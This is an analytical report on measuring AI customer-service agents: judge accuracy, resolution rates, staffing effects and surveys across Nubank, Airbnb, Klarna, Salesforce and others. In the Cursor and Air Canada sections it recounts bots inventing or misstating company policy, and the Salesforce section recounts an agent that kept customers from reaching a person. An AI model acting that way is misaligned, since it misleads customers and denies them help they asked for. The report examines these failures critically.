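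The first version of the address judge had about 12 lines of instructions. It marked the agent down for not asking for an address even when the customer didn't need a new card or had confirmed the address on file. The rewritten version has about 80 lines and first checks whether the customer needs a new card.

This judge's 89% accuracy is the best result in the table, but it comes from only about 27 held-out cases. The judge got 24 of them right, while always giving the more common verdict would have got 21 right. With so few cases, its true accuracy could be roughly 72% to 96%. The published margins of error are below one percentage point for every judge, but they reflect only how much results vary between repeated runs on the same cases.

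The fifth judge checks whether the agent resolved the problem completely. This check is the most relevant to whether a customer still needs a person, but Gupta and colleagues don't report its accuracy.

Imperfect judges also distort failure rates. If a judge is right 80% of the time, on good and bad conversations alike, and the agent fails in 10% of conversations, the judge will report a failure rate of 26% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90%). In live chats, the judges reported average failure rates across the five checks of between 30% and 44% for the four card delivery versions that Alcobaça and colleagues studied. Judge error could account for a good part of that, so the figures are better for comparing versions than for estimating how often the agent gets something wrong.

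In his talk, Mukhopadhyay described an automated judge that grades an agent that carries out money transfers. Over six attempts, the judge's F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, rose from 51% to 79%. Human reviewers scored 80%, so an automated judge can grade about as well as a person and still be wrong fairly often.

Gupta and colleagues also checked whether different models reach the same verdict when they get the same instructions. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

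κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If two judges agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8. On failures to reissue a card, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini, started with a kappa of 0 because the smaller model gave every conversation the same verdict. The rewritten instructions raised this to 0.745, and two other models, GPT-5 and o3, reached 0.95. The new instructions were evidently much clearer. But models can agree while making the same mistake, and the judge that Nubank used for this check disagreed with the analysts in 18% of held-out cases.

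### Whether offline grades predict live results

The card delivery versions with the best offline grades also did best with customers. V8 and V10 reduced the average failure rate by 20 to 25 points compared with V0 and had the largest gains in satisfaction, while V6 barely improved on either measure. Gupta and colleagues conclude that offline grades reliably predict live results.

Nubank's experiments are limited evidence that the judges' grades predict customer satisfaction. The versions built on one another, so they aren't independent tests. Nubank also used the grades to drop unpromising versions, and nobody knows how those would have done with customers. In debt management, the judged failure rate fell by only 3.5 points while satisfaction rose by 40, so the judges seem to have missed most of what customers liked.

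Alcobaça and colleagues compared grades from simulated conversations with grades from live ones and found a correlation of 0.74. They compared only four versions, so chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions, even though its customers wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers.

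Offline and live results differed more clearly at Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Keeta replaced GPT-5.4 in its customer-service agent with a smaller model of its own. Each new version of the model had to score at least as well as its predecessor on 559 simulated cases. It then served customers alongside GPT-5.4, and a person had to approve its release.

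The offline score rose with each of five updates, but live customer satisfaction did not. The first version scored 4.6 points below GPT-5.4 on satisfaction, and the gap grew to 8.0 points after the first update. The model did not match GPT-5.4 until the fourth update. Few customers left ratings, so some of the early drop may be noise, but the offline score did not show that customers remained less satisfied for weeks.

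Offline tests are more useful for narrowing down candidates. Nubank ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations to compare 29 configurations of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) for its card management agent. It chose one based on Qwen3.5, which completed conversations better than the existing agent but failed a check on retrieving information in 35% of cases, compared with 2% for the existing agent. The developers worked on this weakness and then tested the new version live. The self-service rate rose by 8.8 percentage points (8.0 to 9.7), with no clear change in satisfaction.

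This is probably Nubank's best evidence that changing the model can reduce the need for human help. The test compared the new version with the bank's current agent rather than an old bot, and customers were about as satisfied as before.

### Human work removed and created

In card delivery, about 29 fewer customers in every hundred needed help from a human worker. Automated judges also took over much of the work of reading finished conversations, and simulated customers took over some of the testing. Nubank took 212 days to develop ten versions of the card delivery agent and 22 days to develop five versions of its successor. Alcobaça and colleagues attribute the faster development to simulation, but the successor also started with the older agent's instructions and tools.

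The judges first required a lot of human work. Three analysts graded each of the 2,130 cases in the five sets of labelled examples, producing 6,390 verdicts with written explanations. Later judges may need less, since Gupta and Braithwaite recommend only 50 to 100 good examples. Engineers also have to keep the simulator consistent with the bank's real systems, and Alcobaça and colleagues report that most of the engineering effort went into connecting the two.

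The model is not always at fault when an agent fails, so Keeta uses an outside language model to sort failures by cause. If a tool is faulty or a policy is ambiguous, the staff responsible for it have to fix it. Retraining the model on such a case could teach it to work around a broken tool.

The amount of this new work depends mostly on how many kinds of request the agent handles and how often the rules change, much more than on the number of customers. For a bank with millions of contacts a month, 6,390 verdicts add very little work per contact. A company with a few thousand contacts might spend more time building and checking the agent than its workers would have spent answering.

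### A fraud-support agent at NatWest

Nubank compared versions of its card management agent offline by how often they transferred customers unnecessarily. The rate fell from 22.4% for the first version to 16.0% for the one Nubank selected. An agent that never transferred anyone would score perfectly on this measure, so a company also needs to know how often its agent fails to transfer someone who needs a person.

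In *Helping Customers in Distress*, Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in an agent built at the British bank NatWest. When customers report a suspicious or disputed payment, the agent asks them questions and sorts the case into fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive, so that the right specialist team receives it. A phone menu or a worker otherwise does this first questioning and sorting. Specialists still handle the case itself.

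A second program checks for customers who should leave the automated chat, such as those who want to stop or who show signs of vulnerability, and directs them to other help, such as a specialist phone line. Its precision (the share of its transfers that were necessary) and recall (the share of necessary transfers that it made) were both above 90%. If 100 customers need a transfer, 90% on both measures means the program misses ten of them and transfers ten others needlessly.

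Atreya and colleagues measured this with a prepared set of trigger phrases. Real customers may show distress less plainly or never mention it, so the program could miss more distressed customers in practice.

The researchers tested how accurately the agent sorted about 3,000 synthetic cases. A language model played each customer, using transcripts of old phone calls and details of the transactions. With GPT-5, the agent's accuracy was 30.6% higher than that of the bank's older phone system. When the bank's own experts played the customers, the gain was 16.0%. The gain may have been smaller because simulated customers are easier to question than people, or because the two tests used different versions of the agent. Both gains are relative, and NatWest doesn't publish the agent's actual accuracy. If the older system sorted 60% of cases correctly, for example, a 30.6% gain would bring the agent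 to 78%.

An automated judge also graded the conversations. It agreed with the experts 79% to 92% of the time on factual matters such as accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration, when chance alone would produce 50% agreement on a yes-or-no question. Such low agreement on emotion is a serious weakness in a service for distressed customers, especially since, in the Alibaba trial, transfers went worst when customers were already frustrated. Atreya and colleagues suggest that people may need to check emotionally difficult cases.

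They call the agent "deployed" but report no results from live customers. In February 2026, NatWest Group's *Being a trusted partner for tomorrow's banking through technology* still described AI fraud support in the bank's digital assistant, Cora, as a future feature. Cora handled 7.1 million conversations in the first half of 2026 and completed 3.8 million entirely digitally, according to NatWest Group (2026). These totals cover the whole assistant and don't measure the fraud agent's performance.

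## What companies report, and cases where automation failed or was reversed

Nubank publishes changes in its rates but not the rates themselves. Since early 2026, Airbnb, the marketplace for short-term lets, has told shareholders what share of support problems its agent solves without a worker, but it has no comparison group and does not define "solved". Figures like these show that an agent works at scale, but they are harder to compare, even from one quarter to the next at the same company.

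### Airbnb

Airbnb introduced its agent, which it calls an AI assistant, in the United States in April 2025. The agent answers questions about a customer's reservation and can cancel a booking or change its dates. The table gives the rates for four consecutive quarters.

| Quarter | Solved without a worker | Share of what | Support cost per booking, compared with a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
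| Q4 2025 | about a third | issues where users message the agent | – |
| Q1 2026 | over 40% | issues of guests who contact support through the agent | −10% |
| Q2 2026 | nearly 45% | issues that begin with the agent | −16% |
| Q3 2026 | about 40% | all support issues | −17% |

The first three rows come from Airbnb's letters to shareholders for the fourth quarter (Airbnb, 2026), the first quarter and the second quarter. The last row comes from Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026), a Dow Jones item that cites analysts at the investment bank Raymond James.

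The agent's apparent decline between the last two rows probably reflects a change of denominator (see the third column). The analysts put the previous quarter's figure at 33%, and Le Monde Informatique's *Airbnb accélère sa croissance et renforce ses investissements dans l’IA* (2026) also gives a third, so there are two figures for the second quarter, 33% and nearly 45%. Both can be right if about three quarters of all issues began with the agent (0.33 / 0.45 = 0.73), which is plausible because Airbnb was still only planning a voice version for people who telephone. The 33% could also be a mix-up with the figure for the end of 2025, which was also a third, but this is less likely.

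On the wider measure, the agent gained about seven points in one quarter. The published figures don't show whether the agent got better, Airbnb sent it more of the work, or both. If three quarters of issues still began with the agent, it must have solved about 55% of those, up from 45%. If it still solved 45%, nearly nine in ten issues must have begun with it.

News coverage mostly left out the denominator. PYMNTS's *Airbnb Tests AI Search After Automating 45% of Support* (2026) gives the second-quarter rate as a share of user inquiries, and Dina's *‘AI is the best thing to ever happen to Airbnb’* (2026) gives it as a share of issues. If the 33% is right, the figure they reported is about 12 percentage points too high. The omission is partly excusable because Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had described the first-quarter rate on an earnings call as a share of customer inquiries without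 mentioning where they started, according to Customer Experience Dive (2026).

In 2025 Airbnb used a different measure. Fortune (2025) reported in August that the company's agent, then built from 13 specialised models, had reduced the need for human intervention by 15%. Airbnb's third-quarter letter (2025) applied that figure only to the United States. This measure is closer to what a staffing manager needs than a resolution rate, because it tracks demand for workers. An agent may solve a third of the problems people bring to it but reduce demand for workers by much less, because some of those people would otherwise have found the answer on a help page and other customers never use the agent.

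The rise in Airbnb's rate from a third to nearly 45% is still fairly good evidence of progress. Companies often raise their rates by narrowing the work, but Airbnb raised its rate while expanding the agent from English, French and Spanish speakers in three countries at the start of 2026 to more than 50 languages by the summer. There is no particular reason to expect that the new markets brought simpler requests, though they could have.

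Airbnb has published much less about quality. In its letters, it doesn't give a rate of repeat contact or explain whether it counts an issue as resolved when the customer gives up. *AI Agents Handle 30% of Airbnb Customer Support Tickets* (Willing, 2026) reports the company's claim that satisfaction rose but gives no figure. Airbnb also wrote that its agent had been "rated the best AI support assistant in travel". The rating comes from a comparison of six travel platforms by a consulting firm that Airbnb does not name.

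### What the fall in Airbnb's costs shows

Airbnb's support cost per booking fell by about 17% in the third quarter. This figure is harder to inflate than a resolution rate, because a customer who gives up on the agent and calls a worker still costs the company money. But cost per booking is the number of contacts per booking multiplied by the cost of each contact, and an agent mainly affects the cost of each contact. A 17% fall could come from a 7% fall in contacts per booking and an 11% fall in the cost of each contact.

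Airbnb had other reasons to expect fewer contacts. It credits new cancellation policies with reducing them in late 2025. It also redesigned its login page partly to reduce them, and has removed more than 550,000 listings since 2023 under a quality programme. The Raymond James analysts attributed the fall in cost largely to AI, but Airbnb said only that the second-quarter decline was "driven in part" by the agent.

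Savings also grew more slowly than automation. Between the second and third quarters, the share of all issues solved without a worker apparently rose by seven points, while the annual fall in cost went from about 16% to just over 17%. This is partly because the third-quarter figure is a comparison with the third quarter of 2025, when the American agent was already well established. The agent may also be taking the quick problems and leaving workers the slow ones, so a company that solves 40% of its issues without a worker cannot count on cutting its support budget by 40%.

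### Klarna

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time workers and matched human workers on customer satisfaction. It also reported that customers finished in under two minutes, compared with 11 before, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%.

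The two-thirds figure counts chats that the assistant handled, which it may not have resolved. The figure of 700 workers is an estimate. If workers had handled the 2.3 million chats one at a time, at 11 minutes each, Klarna would have needed about 2,800 people working 150 hours a month. Workers usually have several chats open at once, and with three each, as in the Alibaba trial, the number falls to about 940. To get to 700, Klarna must have assumed that its workers handled even more chats at once, or that some of the chats would never have reached a worker. The second is quite likely, because people ask a free and instant chatbot things they would not wait in a queue to ask.

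In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person. He said the company had given too much weight to cost when organising this work, which had lowered quality. The new staff would work remotely and, like Uber drivers, choose their own hours. Klarna began with a small pilot.

Klarna brought back the option of talking to a person while automating more of its customer service overall, although many headlines presented the change as the end of its experiment. In November 2025 the company said that its assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time workers, more than before the change, and put the savings at $60 million.

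The episode makes Klarna's first figures less convincing as evidence of quality. Klarna reported satisfaction on a par with human workers, faster answers and fewer repeat inquiries, but none of these figures revealed the quality problem that Siemiatkowski later described. Average satisfaction can hide such a problem. If most customers have a simple question about a payment date and like the quick answer, a minority with a disputed charge can have a bad experience without lowering the average much. This explanation is a guess, because Klarna has not published the scores by type of request.

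### Salesforce

Salesforce, a business software company, sells a product for building AI agents called Agentforce and has used it on its own help site since October 2024. In February 2025 it reported that the agent had handled 380,000 conversations, resolved 84% of them and passed 2% to a person. Salesforce publishes these results partly to advertise the product.

The remaining 14% of conversations were neither resolved nor transferred. Presumably most of these customers gave up, contacted the company another way or opened a support case themselves. The 2% transfer rate is good news only if the other customers did not want a transfer.

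Salesforce later said its staff at first celebrated when its AI agent transferred only about 1% of conversations to a human worker. Then they read the conversations and found customers asking for a person while the agent kept trying to help. Salesforce made it easier to reach a worker, and the transfer rate rose to about 5%. The higher rate made the agent look less capable, but customers got better service. Staff discovered the problem by reading finished conversations, which is work that companies can easily cut because customers don't see it.

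Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast published around the start of September 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because it needed fewer people. Salesforce later said that its AI agent had reduced the number of support cases, that it no longer replaced all the support engineers who left, and that it had moved hundreds of others into areas such as sales and professional services.

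The agent alone probably does not account for the whole reduction of 4,000 staff. In July 2025, VentureBeat reported that the agent had reduced Salesforce's support load by about 5%. The gap between that and the 44% fall in headcount is too wide to explain by differences in the periods or kinds of work the figures may cover, or by the high cost of the engineers who take complex cases, which might make a small fall in cases save more than expected. Ordinary turnover, transfers and cost-cutting probably account for much of the rest. Salesforce has not published a breakdown, so the fall in headcount is weak evidence of how many people its agent can replace.

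Vendors also quote averages across all their clients. Intercom, which publishes its counting rule, put Fin's average resolution rate at about two thirds around the start of 2026. That figure counts an unknown number of customers who left with a wrong answer as resolved, and it covers only conversations in which Fin took part. Airbnb's 40% is a share of all issues, so it may be as good a result or better.

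### Job cuts at Commonwealth Bank

Companies choose which successes to publish, but failures become public when someone notices the error, can prove it, and is annoyed enough to complain publicly or go to court. The cases below show how an error gets past a company and who might have stopped it. We can't tell from them how common such errors are, because nobody has published how many conversations these bots handled correctly.

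In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot on its phone lines. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which represents the workers, replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, admitting that it had not adequately considered all the relevant factors and that the jobs were not redundant.

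The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week should have raised doubts about whether the bot could replace 45 workers. That is about 44 calls per worker. If each call took ten minutes, they would fill a little over seven hours, or roughly one working day in five, and the bot would have replaced only nine or ten full-time jobs. To justify 45, the calls would have had to last most of an hour each.

The bank wrongly forecast how much work would be left after the bot launched. There is no sign that the bot gave customers wrong answers. The staff who answered the phones spotted the mistake, but a manager could have found it without a tribunal by comparing queues and overtime before and after the launch. The bank could also have waited before making permanent cuts. A few weeks of data after a launch are a weak basis for them, because call volumes vary with the season and with whatever the bank has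 recently changed.

### An invented rule at Cursor

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a popular AI tool for writing software, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed customer support, and a bot called "Sam" replied that a subscription covered only one device as a security measure. The bot had made up this policy, and the logouts were caused by a fault.

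Programmers commonly work on more than one machine, so the supposed rule angered users. The user posted the reply on Reddit, and others said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, then wrote publicly that users could use several machines and that the reply had come from an AI support bot. Truell traced the logouts to a change meant to make login sessions more secure. The company refunded the user and began labelling AI replies to support emails.

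The bot's instructions presumably contained nothing about the logouts, because the company did not yet know about the fault. An agent most needs to transfer the customer to a person in this situation. A worker who had never heard of a one-device rule would probably have asked a colleague, and two or three such questions would have alerted the engineers. Customers who believed the bot also had no reason to report the fault, since they thought the logouts were company policy.

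The label would also have helped, because customers who know they are talking to software can treat a surprising answer with some suspicion, whereas an email signed with a first name looks like an official statement. But labelling only shifts the work of checking to the customer, who usually can't do it.

Under a counting rule like Intercom's, a customer who read Sam's email, believed it and cancelled without complaining would have counted as a successful resolution. The company learned of the error within days because its customers were programmers who discussed their experiences in public. Customers of a gas supplier or an insurer seldom do that, so a similar fabrication there could go unnoticed for much longer.

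### Air Canada and liability for an agent's statements

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, applied within the 90 days and was refused.

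Moffatt later sent the airline a screenshot of the conversation. A worker admitted that the chatbot had been misleading and promised to pass the problem on so that it could be corrected, but the airline still refused the refund. Escalating a case to a person does little for the customer if that person has no authority to honour what the AI agent promised. The airline should also have compared the chatbot's answers with its policy page earlier, which any employee could have done in minutes.

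Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, and won in February 2024. The tribunal found the company liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, which Moffatt reasonably relied on and lost money as a result. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

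Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It held that the chatbot was part of the company's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

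This tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the sum was tiny. But the tribunal applied ordinary negligence law, and its reasoning would probably persuade judges elsewhere. That reasoning also does not depend on how the software works. Moffatt's conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot was probably scripted, and its error could have come from a badly written template. A language model can also make errors that nobody wrote, and companies would find it hard to argue that this should make them less responsible.

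In a later American case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong and the journalist had not believed the claim. A company that put similar warnings on its customer-service agent would have a weaker case, because customers are asking the company about its own rules and have nobody better to ask. The harm was also different, since Walters sued over damage to reputation and Moffatt had spent money relying on the chatbot's answer.

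If other courts follow the Canadian reasoning, companies will be as legally responsible for what an AI agent tells customers as for what a human worker tells them. A wrong answer about a single fare costs a few hundred dollars, but an agent that gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks could create thousands of such claims before anyone at the company reads one of the conversations.

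## Surveys of developers, managers and customers

Airbnb, Klarna and Salesforce publish figures about their agents, but most companies don't. Surveys cover some of the others, as well as customers. But respondents may want their own projects to look good, and companies that sell agents paid for some of the most quoted surveys.

### Developers

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, questioned people who build agents. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of which concerned deployed systems, including pilots. Respondents could skip any question, so some results come from only a few dozen answers.

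| Finding about deployed agents | Share | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 (survey) |
| Runs fewer than five steps | 47% | 60 (survey) |
| People check whether the output is correct | 74% | 31 (survey) |
| An automated judge checks it | 52% | 31 (survey) |
| The team has no formal benchmark | 75% | 20 (interviews) |
| Mainly serves the company's own employees | 52% | 67 (survey) |

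An agent can do a good deal of customer service in ten steps. For example, the agent in τ-bench's invented shop could probably complete Mei Davis's refund with fewer than ten tool calls. Pan and colleagues also don't make it quite clear who intervenes. They write of "human intervention" in one place and "user intervention" in another, and the user of a customer-service agent is the customer. Some of these interventions may therefore be a customer answering a question, with no worker involved.

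The 74% figure means that about three quarters of teams use people to check results, and many of them use automated judges too. Pan and colleagues describe it as the share of agents that depend primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could tick several methods, so it doesn't show which one they mainly relied on. With only 31 answers, even a random sample would leave a margin of error from about 57% to 86%.

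Pan and colleagues define a benchmark as a fixed set of tasks with known right answers. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 15 had no benchmark and relied on live comparisons, user feedback and monitoring. The other five had built their own, mostly from old logs, test cases and support tickets. Only 39% of the developers surveyed had compared their agent with an alternative such as older software or human workers, so most had never measured how much more often their agent fails than a person does.

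### Why developers limit autonomy

Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 fix the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that handles insurance claims looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It does each task without human help but cannot change the order or add another task.

Developers told the interviewers that they limit the number of steps partly because an agent's plans vary from run to run and because complex problems produce more errors. Even an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), and thirty steps only 55% of the time, if errors are independent. A person who checks the work after ten steps can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it.

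Developers also often learn of mistakes late. Programmers can test an agent's code within minutes, but the insurance team finds out about a bad decision only when a patient's approval is delayed or somebody loses money. Until then, an expert's opinion is the only check. Two of the teams, including the insurance team, have an automated judge score its confidence in each answer, then send experts the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

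Some teams also limited what their agents could change. Six gave their agents read-only access, and three let them act only in a simulation or a copy of the real system. Agents that served outside customers had some of the tightest restrictions, such as fixed sequences of actions and required human approval at critical steps.

These limits let companies use agents that their own developers consider unreliable. They also make the 68% a poor measure of what the agents could do, because a company may stop a capable agent after five steps if the sixth would involve spending money.

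The interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and much stronger models have since replaced these. Better models make long plans safer, so the typical limit has probably risen. They help less with slow feedback or with old company systems that an agent cannot easily connect to. Pan and colleagues expect that human checks may remain as a deliberate part of the design.

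Pan and colleagues found respondents through their professional networks, an online course and events for agent developers, several of them connected with the University of California, Berkeley. Most interviewed teams were in the Americas, and some companies' policies would not have let staff take part. The researchers therefore present the results as evidence of how developers approach the problem and warn against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They also set out to study successful deployments, so the sample leaves out teams that gave up. Few of the interviews concerned customer service, and one of those was about a tool for a company's own customer-care staff. Companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP supported the research with gifts.

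### Managers

In July and August 2026, the research firm Gartner, which sells advice to managers, surveyed 275 heads of customer service. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21% said their organisation had cut its human workforce because of AI. Those organisations cut it by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. Averaged over all the organisations surveyed, counting each equally regardless of size, the cut is about 3.5% (0.21 × 16.7).

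The share of service leaders cutting staff because of AI has barely changed. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) found that 20% of 321 service leaders had done so. Agent use grew quickly over roughly the same period. Salesforce's *State of Service* (2026), a survey of 3,075 service professionals, found that 66% of service organisations used agents in spring 2026, up from 39% a year earlier. The surveys reached different people, and Salesforce sells agents, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many companies start using agents without cutting staff.

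Most organizations that want fewer workers are reducing staff gradually. In Gartner's summer survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze, 39% were moving workers to other departments, and 20% used forced reductions. An earlier survey, which Gartner (2026) published in April, found that 63% were gradually reducing frontline staff by not replacing people who left. That figure seems hard to reconcile with the 21% that had cut their workforce because of AI. Some may have barely started, and others may not attribute the reduction to AI. Either way, the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

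In the summer survey, 7% of leaders said they had rehired workers after earlier staff cuts, and 11% planned to do so within 18 months. If all the rehiring followed AI-related cuts, about a third of the companies that made such cuts have already rehired. The Gartner analyst Kathy Ross told Gibson that companies end up rehiring when they cut staff based on what they expect AI to do rather than what it has been shown to do. Commonwealth Bank's 45 cancelled redundancies fit that description. Gartner has publicly predicted that half of the companies that cut service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027, so it has some interest in finding early signs of rehiring.

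Managers' opinions of whether AI has paid off depend on what they compare it with. Only 4% of organisations in the summer survey had got the return they expected, according to Gibson's *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (2026). In Salesforce's survey, 70% of organisations with agents saw "measurable value" within 60 days. An agent that saved $100,000 instead of an expected $1 million would fall short in the first survey but count as measurable value in the second.

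Salesforce's respondents also reported that AI did the work without a person in 40% of the cases it was used to resolve, which is closer to a measure of reliability. This figure comes from what staff said, and a company with a thousand cases a month may count as much as one with a million, although Salesforce presents it as the share of interactions that AI completes alone. Only 66% said that their organisation tracks AI resolution rates, so some of the others were presumably guessing. Respondents did not know who had commissioned the survey, which removes one source of bias, but Salesforce still chose the questions and decided which answers to emphasise.

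### Employment figures

Employment data avoid some of the problems with managers' answers because they count lost jobs whether or not managers attribute the losses to AI. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported that the number of call-centre workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, and had not done so in any earlier quarter since the data began in 2009.

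The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but the timing is weak evidence that chatbots caused it. Revelio Labs has a better comparison from middle-income countries, where call-centre employment used to move in step with other office and administrative work. After ChatGPT appeared, call-centre employment stalled or shrank while other office employment kept growing. A general slowdown would probably have affected both. The comparison still can't separate the effect of agents from that of other changes in customer service, such as better apps and websites that give people less reason to call.

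The number of customer service representatives has fallen similarly in the United States. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, cites official statistics that put it at 2,859,000 in 2023 and 2,753,000 now, a drop of 3.7%. The magazine estimates that between 30% and 45% of workers in American contact centres leave each year. At 30%, an employer could cut its staff by 3.7% by not replacing one in eight of the workers who leave in a single year, so large numbers of jobs can disappear with very few layoffs.

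The Philippines, where many foreign companies send their customer-service work, is an exception. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That total includes other office and technology work, so its growth doesn't contradict the global decline in call centres. AI may even have contributed to the growth. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that software that reduces language barriers makes it easier for companies to trade labour across borders. AI could therefore remove call-centre jobs in one country while adding them in another.

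Headcount is a poor measure of an agent's reliability because it also depends on many other things. Suppose an agent solves 20% of a company's contacts, and contacts rise from 100,000 to 125,000 a month. Workers still have to handle 100,000, so the company needs as many workers as before. This is plausible, since 55% of the leaders in Gartner's October 2025 survey reported stable staffing and higher volumes. A company that loses customers, moves work abroad or lets its queues grow can also employ fewer people even if its agent solves nothing.

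Headcount is also slow to reflect changes in reliability. If an agent starts making more mistakes in March, customers will notice that month, but the company may not hire anyone until the autumn. The employment figures are better evidence that agents have not yet replaced most customer-service workers. If agents could already do 80% of the work at an acceptable standard and most companies had adopted them, a worldwide decline in employment of only 5.3% would be hard to explain.

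### Customers

Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March. Of these, 87% considered it essential that companies using generative AI for customer service let customers reach a person. Half said that AI made service easier.

Customers might want a person available even if an AI agent has solved all their problems so far, so the 87% doesn't necessarily measure how well AI works, though it is sometimes read that way. The survey suggests that offering a person could increase the use of AI agents. When customers who refused to deal with AI said what might change their minds, the most common answer was the ability to switch to a human. In Salesforce's survey, 77% of companies with customer-facing AI said that customers could ask for a person at any point, so nearly a quarter presumably don't allow it.

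Gartner also found that 58% of customers who use generative AI have had it complete a task for them, such as booking an appointment. Among business customers, the figure was 74%. Someone who has succeeded once and failed nine times counts toward the 58%, so the figure shows how widely people have tried this but doesn't measure how often it works.

The survey by Ada and NewtonX comes closer to measuring a success rate. Between December 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 2,000 consumers who had used AI customer service in the past year. Only 24% said that AI alone had fully resolved the issue in their latest contact, according to Ada. The other 76% went on to a human worker, got only part of what they needed or gave up. Of the consumers who explained what had gone wrong in failed contacts, 74% said the AI had not understood them, 56% said the problem was too complex for it, and 50% said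 it kept repeating the same unhelpful answer.

Ada sells customer-service agents, and its sales pitch is that most companies run their agents badly and that Ada can help them do better. The low figure of 24% supports that pitch. It could still be accurate, but Ada had little reason to look for a way of counting that would have raised it, such as including people who got most of what they wanted.

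Ada and NewtonX also surveyed 500 managers responsible for AI in customer service. About 55% of the businesses combine results for software and workers, so they could not check the consumers' complaint against their own data. Only 22% of managers named a better resolution rate as a benefit of AI. Ada's *Agentic CX in 2026* (2026) ranks it seventh among the benefits, behind others such as speed and cost, while NewtonX's account of the same survey ranks it ninth.

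### How both sides can be right

Intercom's clients average a resolution rate of about two thirds, while consumers say that AI fully solved 24% of their problems. Much of the difference could come from what each side counts.

Companies measure an agent's success per conversation, while consumer surveys measure it per person. If one customer of an online shop asks the agent ten times where a parcel is and gets a correct answer each time, and another disputes a charge once without getting it resolved, the company counts ten successes in eleven conversations, or 91%. In a survey that asks each customer about their latest contact, the success rate is one in two, or 50%. Simple questions usually outnumber disputes, and people who ask them often come back with more, so this effect will tend to make the company's figure higher.

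Customers who leave a chat without saying so make the difference larger. A company knows when a caller hangs up, but a chat customer may just stop typing. *The Co-Production of Service* (2020), a study of text conversations at a telecommunications company, notes that customers can even leave the queue without the company noticing.

The conversations in *The Co-Production of Service* were also partly asynchronous. Either side could take a while to reply, so a long silence did not necessarily mean the customer had left.

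In Ada and NewtonX's results, AI fully solved the problem for 24 out of 100 consumers, and 11 gave up without complaining to anyone. The two companies' announcements don't break down the other 65. Suppose 30 of them reached a worker and 35 got part of an answer and left. A company serving these consumers would then see 70 conversations that ended without a transfer. If it counts silence after an answer as success, it could report a resolution rate of up to 70%, even though only 24 customers would say that AI had solved their problem.

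Relying on memory probably lowers consumers' answers. Their latest contact may have been months ago, and people are more likely to remember an hour lost to a billing error than a delivery date they got in ten seconds. They also can't always tell an AI agent from an older chatbot or a person. Some will have blamed "AI" for the failures of an old scripted chatbot, and others, like the Cursor customer who got an email from "Sam", may have mistaken an agent for a person. The 24% therefore covers everything consumers think of as AI service, including software much worse than the best current agents.

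Customer service staff may overestimate how much customers trust AI. In Salesforce's survey, 65% of service professionals said that their customers fully trust AI. Salesforce compares this with a consumer survey by the research firm Metrigy, in which fewer than 44% trusted AI to handle their customer-service needs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of staff and the second a share of consumers. Still, staff mostly hear from customers who complain or ask for help, so they may never learn about those who stopped using the agent because they don't trust it.

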